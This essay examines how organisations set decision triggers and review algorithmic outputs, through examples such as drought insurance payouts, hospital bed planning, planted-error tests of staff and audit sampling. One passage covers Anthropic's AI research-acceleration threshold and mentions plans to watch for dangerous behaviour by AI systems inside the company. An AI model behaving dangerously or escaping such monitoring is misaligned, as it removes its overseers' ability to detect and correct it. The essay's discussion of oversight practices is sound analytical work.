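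According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in November that the recent pace was about twice the earlier one, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. METR's Ajeya Cotra interpreted the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Because the estimate is so close to two and the range is so wide, the chance that the pace has really doubled is about even. That is enough for someone who would act on an even chance to treat the threshold as met, but someone who wanted to be 90 percent sure should wait. The phrase "observe or expect" does not specify how sure the company has to be.

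It is reasonable to let a trigger rely on expectations, because test results show faster progress only after the research behind them is over, and a company that waited for proof might strengthen its safeguards too late. The Bangladesh trigger also relied on a forecast, but outsiders could check it against the river within days. Zinner notes that Anthropic's filing does not identify the future models, the amount of acceleration or the date, and that the company redacted forecasts from METR's public report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish promising a further report on where the company stands against its policy.

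The action attached to the threshold also leaves room for judgment. The policy includes plans to record critical development work, look for dangerous behaviour by people or AI systems inside the company, and test models' alignment more systematically. Anthropic was still evaluating the implications when it announced that it had met the threshold, whereas the agencies in Bangladesh had decided before the season began what would follow from meeting theirs.

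### When to reopen a trigger

A trigger gives little protection if people can change it whenever it becomes inconvenient, but it may keep producing the wrong result if nobody can change it. Malawi had drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency, which paid out when a model estimated that a drought had affected enough people. In 2016 the government declared a disaster and millions of people needed food, but the model's estimate was too low for a payout. The estimate was based on a slow-maturing maize, although many farmers had switched to a faster variety that needed rain at different times. The agency corrected the error and agreed that November to pay about $8 million, months after the disaster declaration.

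The people who set a trigger should reopen it when they find a false assumption like this, when a new forecasting model replaces the old one, or when the planned action no longer works or costs far more than expected. False alarms justify reopening it only if there are more of them than the trigger's designers accepted. In the invented record, three of ten releases were wasted, which is what a 50 percent trigger should produce.

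A change in values is also a legitimate reason, if the person with the decision right makes the change openly and, if possible, well before the next crossing. The Pacific fishery council asked for a gentler rule on widow rockfish after seeing how far the existing rule would cut the catch, which made it harder to tell whether the gentler rule was better or just more convenient. Anthropic timed one revision better. In April 2026, after readers pointed out unclear wording, it clarified its definition of the AI research threshold, seven months before announcing that it had met the threshold.

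Emergencies may still justify an exception. The agreement can name one person who may stop or force a release and require that person to give a written reason the same day. It can also leave the trigger unchanged for the next case.

### A record for a capacity decision

When no trigger settles the matter, a short record can separate the algorithm's output from the human choice. Here is one for the 25-bed ward, where patients stay five days on average. The hospital expects 4.6 arrivals a day over a 90-day winter and could staff extra beds for $500 each per day. The figures are invented, except for the refusals, which are calculated from them with the Erlang B formula.

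| Entry | Winter beds |
|---|---|
| Question | How many beds should the ward staff from December to February? |
| Output | With 25 beds, the ward would refuse about 10% of patients, or 43 people |
| Assumptions | 4.6 arrivals a day; five-day average stay; patients who find no bed go elsewhere |
| Owner of the figures | Operations analyst |
| Who may change the assumptions | Head of patient flow |
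| Most sensitive assumption | With 28 beds, an average stay of 5.5 days would raise refusals from 21 to 36 |
| Options | 25 beds: 43 refusals, no extra cost. 28 beds: 21 refusals, $135,000. 30 beds: 12 refusals, $225,000 |
| Choice | 28 beds |
| Value judgment | Avoiding a 40-minute transfer is worth about $6,000 per patient, but not $10,000 |
| Decider | Chief operating officer |
| Reopen if | The average stay exceeds 5.5 days for two weeks, or the nearest hospital closes beds |

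The first three extra beds prevent 22 refusals for $135,000, or about $6,000 per refusal prevented. The next two prevent nine for $90,000, or $10,000 per refusal. Without the entry on values, a reader might think the formula had "required" 28 beds. The entry lets a doctor who believes transfers are dangerous argue that preventing a refusal is worth $10,000, and an accountant argue that even $6,000 is too much, without either disputing the forecast.

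The record should be written before the results are known. In 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall their estimates, people tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. A manager who relies on memory after a bad winter may therefore believe that the shortage was obvious all along. This finding supports writing the probabilities down, but it does not show that people with records make better choices. The layout above is only advice.

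### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

Agreeing with an algorithm is easier than overriding it if only overrides need a written reason. Requiring a reason for every decision removes that difference but can take too long. An official who spent two minutes explaining each decision on 200 benefit claims would need 400 minutes. Instead, the software could pick ten claims at random after the official has decided, whether or not the official agreed with the output, and the official would explain only those. That would take 20 minutes, and the official would not know in advance which decisions would need explaining. The law may require fuller reasons for some decisions, such as refusals.

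A useful reason for a decision cites a fact from the claimant's file and explains why it matters. "Matches the score" should not count. Reviewers should still be cautious about the reasons they are given, since most analysts in the coin-flip trial repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices. Reviewers can also ask what fact would have changed the decision, which is harder to answer by copying the agent.

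Indirect evidence supports this practice. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that students doing a simulated flight task made fewer omission and commission errors if they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Being accountable for other aspects of the task did not help in the same way. The experiment did not compare requiring reasons only for overrides with requiring them for every decision, so the case for requiring them for every decision rests on the argument about incentives.

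### Planting errors

An office can plant some wrong outputs to test whether its staff are checking them. Airports test screeners this way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. If a screener misses one, the software reveals it, so no passenger is at risk. An office that plants a wrong benefit score likewise has to intercept the case before anyone receives a decision.

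Planted errors also help estimate how many real errors get through. If an office plants P errors and staff catch p of them, and staff also catch r real errors, then the estimated total of real errors is

R = r × P / p

Software engineers have planted errors in programs since the 1970s to estimate how many real bugs remain. Suppose staff reviewing an algorithm's scores catch 30 of 50 planted errors and 24 real ones. The estimated total is 24 × 50/30, or 40 real errors, so about 16 got through. With 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 72 percent, which would put the number missed between 9 and 28. The formula also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, so an office that plants only absurd scores will underestimate how many real errors its staff missed.

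If an organisation tests staff by planting errors in the algorithm's output, staff who override everything will catch every error. The test therefore also needs some correct outputs that look odd, to measure how often people reject good advice.

Rare errors are hard to catch even for people who are trying. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in 2005 that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7 percent of them when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Planting errors makes errors more common, so it may improve the vigilance it is supposed to measure, which is welcome as long as the office keeps planting them.

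Exposing people to a system's errors during training can also help. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated assistant. Those who had received wrong advice during training later checked the assistant more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. This is some of the most direct evidence for any practice in this section, but it comes from one small laboratory experiment.

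The results can also mislead managers about why errors go uncorrected. Staff in the overworked office study a fifth of cases, while those in the fearful office study every case but act on only a fifth of their disagreements. If staff in both recognise every planted error they study, both offices will correct 20 percent of the planted errors. An anonymous button marked "I think this is wrong" would let managers tell the offices apart, because the overworked staff would flag 20 percent of the errors and the fearful staff close to 100 percent. Using the test to punish individuals would probably discourage staff from pressing the button.

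### Checking the agreements

An audit works better when it covers the decisions where staff agreed with the algorithm's output as well as the ones where they overrode it. Auditors tend to look at overrides because the disagreement is visible. Suppose staff make 1,000 decisions and override the output in 50. If auditors review only those 50, they learn nothing about the other 950. They can also draw a random sample of the 950 and give the files to a second person who can see neither the output nor the first decision. If that person finds 5 mistakes in a sample of 100, the office can expect about 48 among the 950.

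Even if a random sample of 100 cases contains no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as about 3 percent, or 28 of the 950 cases. An office worried about a particular group, such as claimants who scored just below the threshold, should sample that group separately, because a random sample of all cases may include too few of them.

The office can then compare overrides with what happened afterwards, but it should also ask each official whether they thought the prediction was wrong or accepted it and disagreed with the threshold. Outcomes can test overrides based on doubts about the prediction. Disagreements with the threshold should go to whoever may change it. If 15 officials independently decide that the threshold is too harsh on people leaving hospital, that may be a reason to reconsider it, but a report that only counted 15 deviations would hide the pattern.

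When an override is based on a prediction, the office, like the bail researchers, sees the outcome of only the choice that was made. Assigning cases to staff at random, much as the bail courts do, allows a fairer comparison between people who override often and people who seldom do than a simple league table of override rates does.

### How much review a decision deserves

These practices take time, so if an organisation adds them without reducing caseloads, staff will fill in the forms without having read the files. It is better to base the caseload on the time that careful work needs. Suppose a quarter of an officer's files need 24 minutes each and the rest need four. The average is nine minutes, so an eight-hour day has room for 53 files. A manager who assigns 60 has decided that some files will get less attention than they need, and should say which ones.

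When staff refer hard cases to a supervisor, the supervisor still has to review them. If staff refer 15 cases a day and the supervisor can review only 10, 100 will be waiting after 20 working days. Bain & Company warns that AI may lead teams to escalate decisions faster than their leaders can handle them.

A review is worth its cost when

q × g > c

where q is the chance that it improves the decision, g is the average gain when it does, and c is the cost of the review, including delay. If a $20 review improves one stock order in 100 by $500, it gains $5 on average and the shop should skip it. If it improves one hospital discharge in 20 by the equivalent of $2,000, it gains $100. The hard part is g, which again requires a value judgment, but even a rough figure can rule out many reviews.

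Consultants and business researchers usually sort decisions by similar criteria. MIT CISR, a research centre on information systems, bases its AI Decision Matrix on ambiguity and risk, drawing on thirty interviews with executives. *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (2026) contrasts routine quality inspection in a factory with the one-off choice of where to build the factory. Deloitte describes how the software company Atlassian regularly revisits which tasks AI should handle and which need a person. None of these sources reports testing whether organisations that use these frameworks or practices decide better.

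Risk and ambiguity are sensible criteria, but they can lead an organisation to overlook a small decision that it makes thousands of times. A wrong rule for setting all reorder points may cost a great deal, even if a wrong reorder point for one screw costs almost nothing, so review time is usually better spent on the rule. Rogers and Blenko note that some companies use RAPID only for their top 10 or 20 decisions. For many organisations, the thresholds in their software belong on that list.

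Below that level, a person can often accept the output without a form or a second opinion. If every reasonable set of values leads to the same choice, recording the values adds nothing. The same is true when the choice has little effect and is easy to undo, such as the order in which a warehouse worker collects listed items. Checking an occasional sample is enough to see whether those decisions are still as harmless as when the organisation stopped reviewing them.
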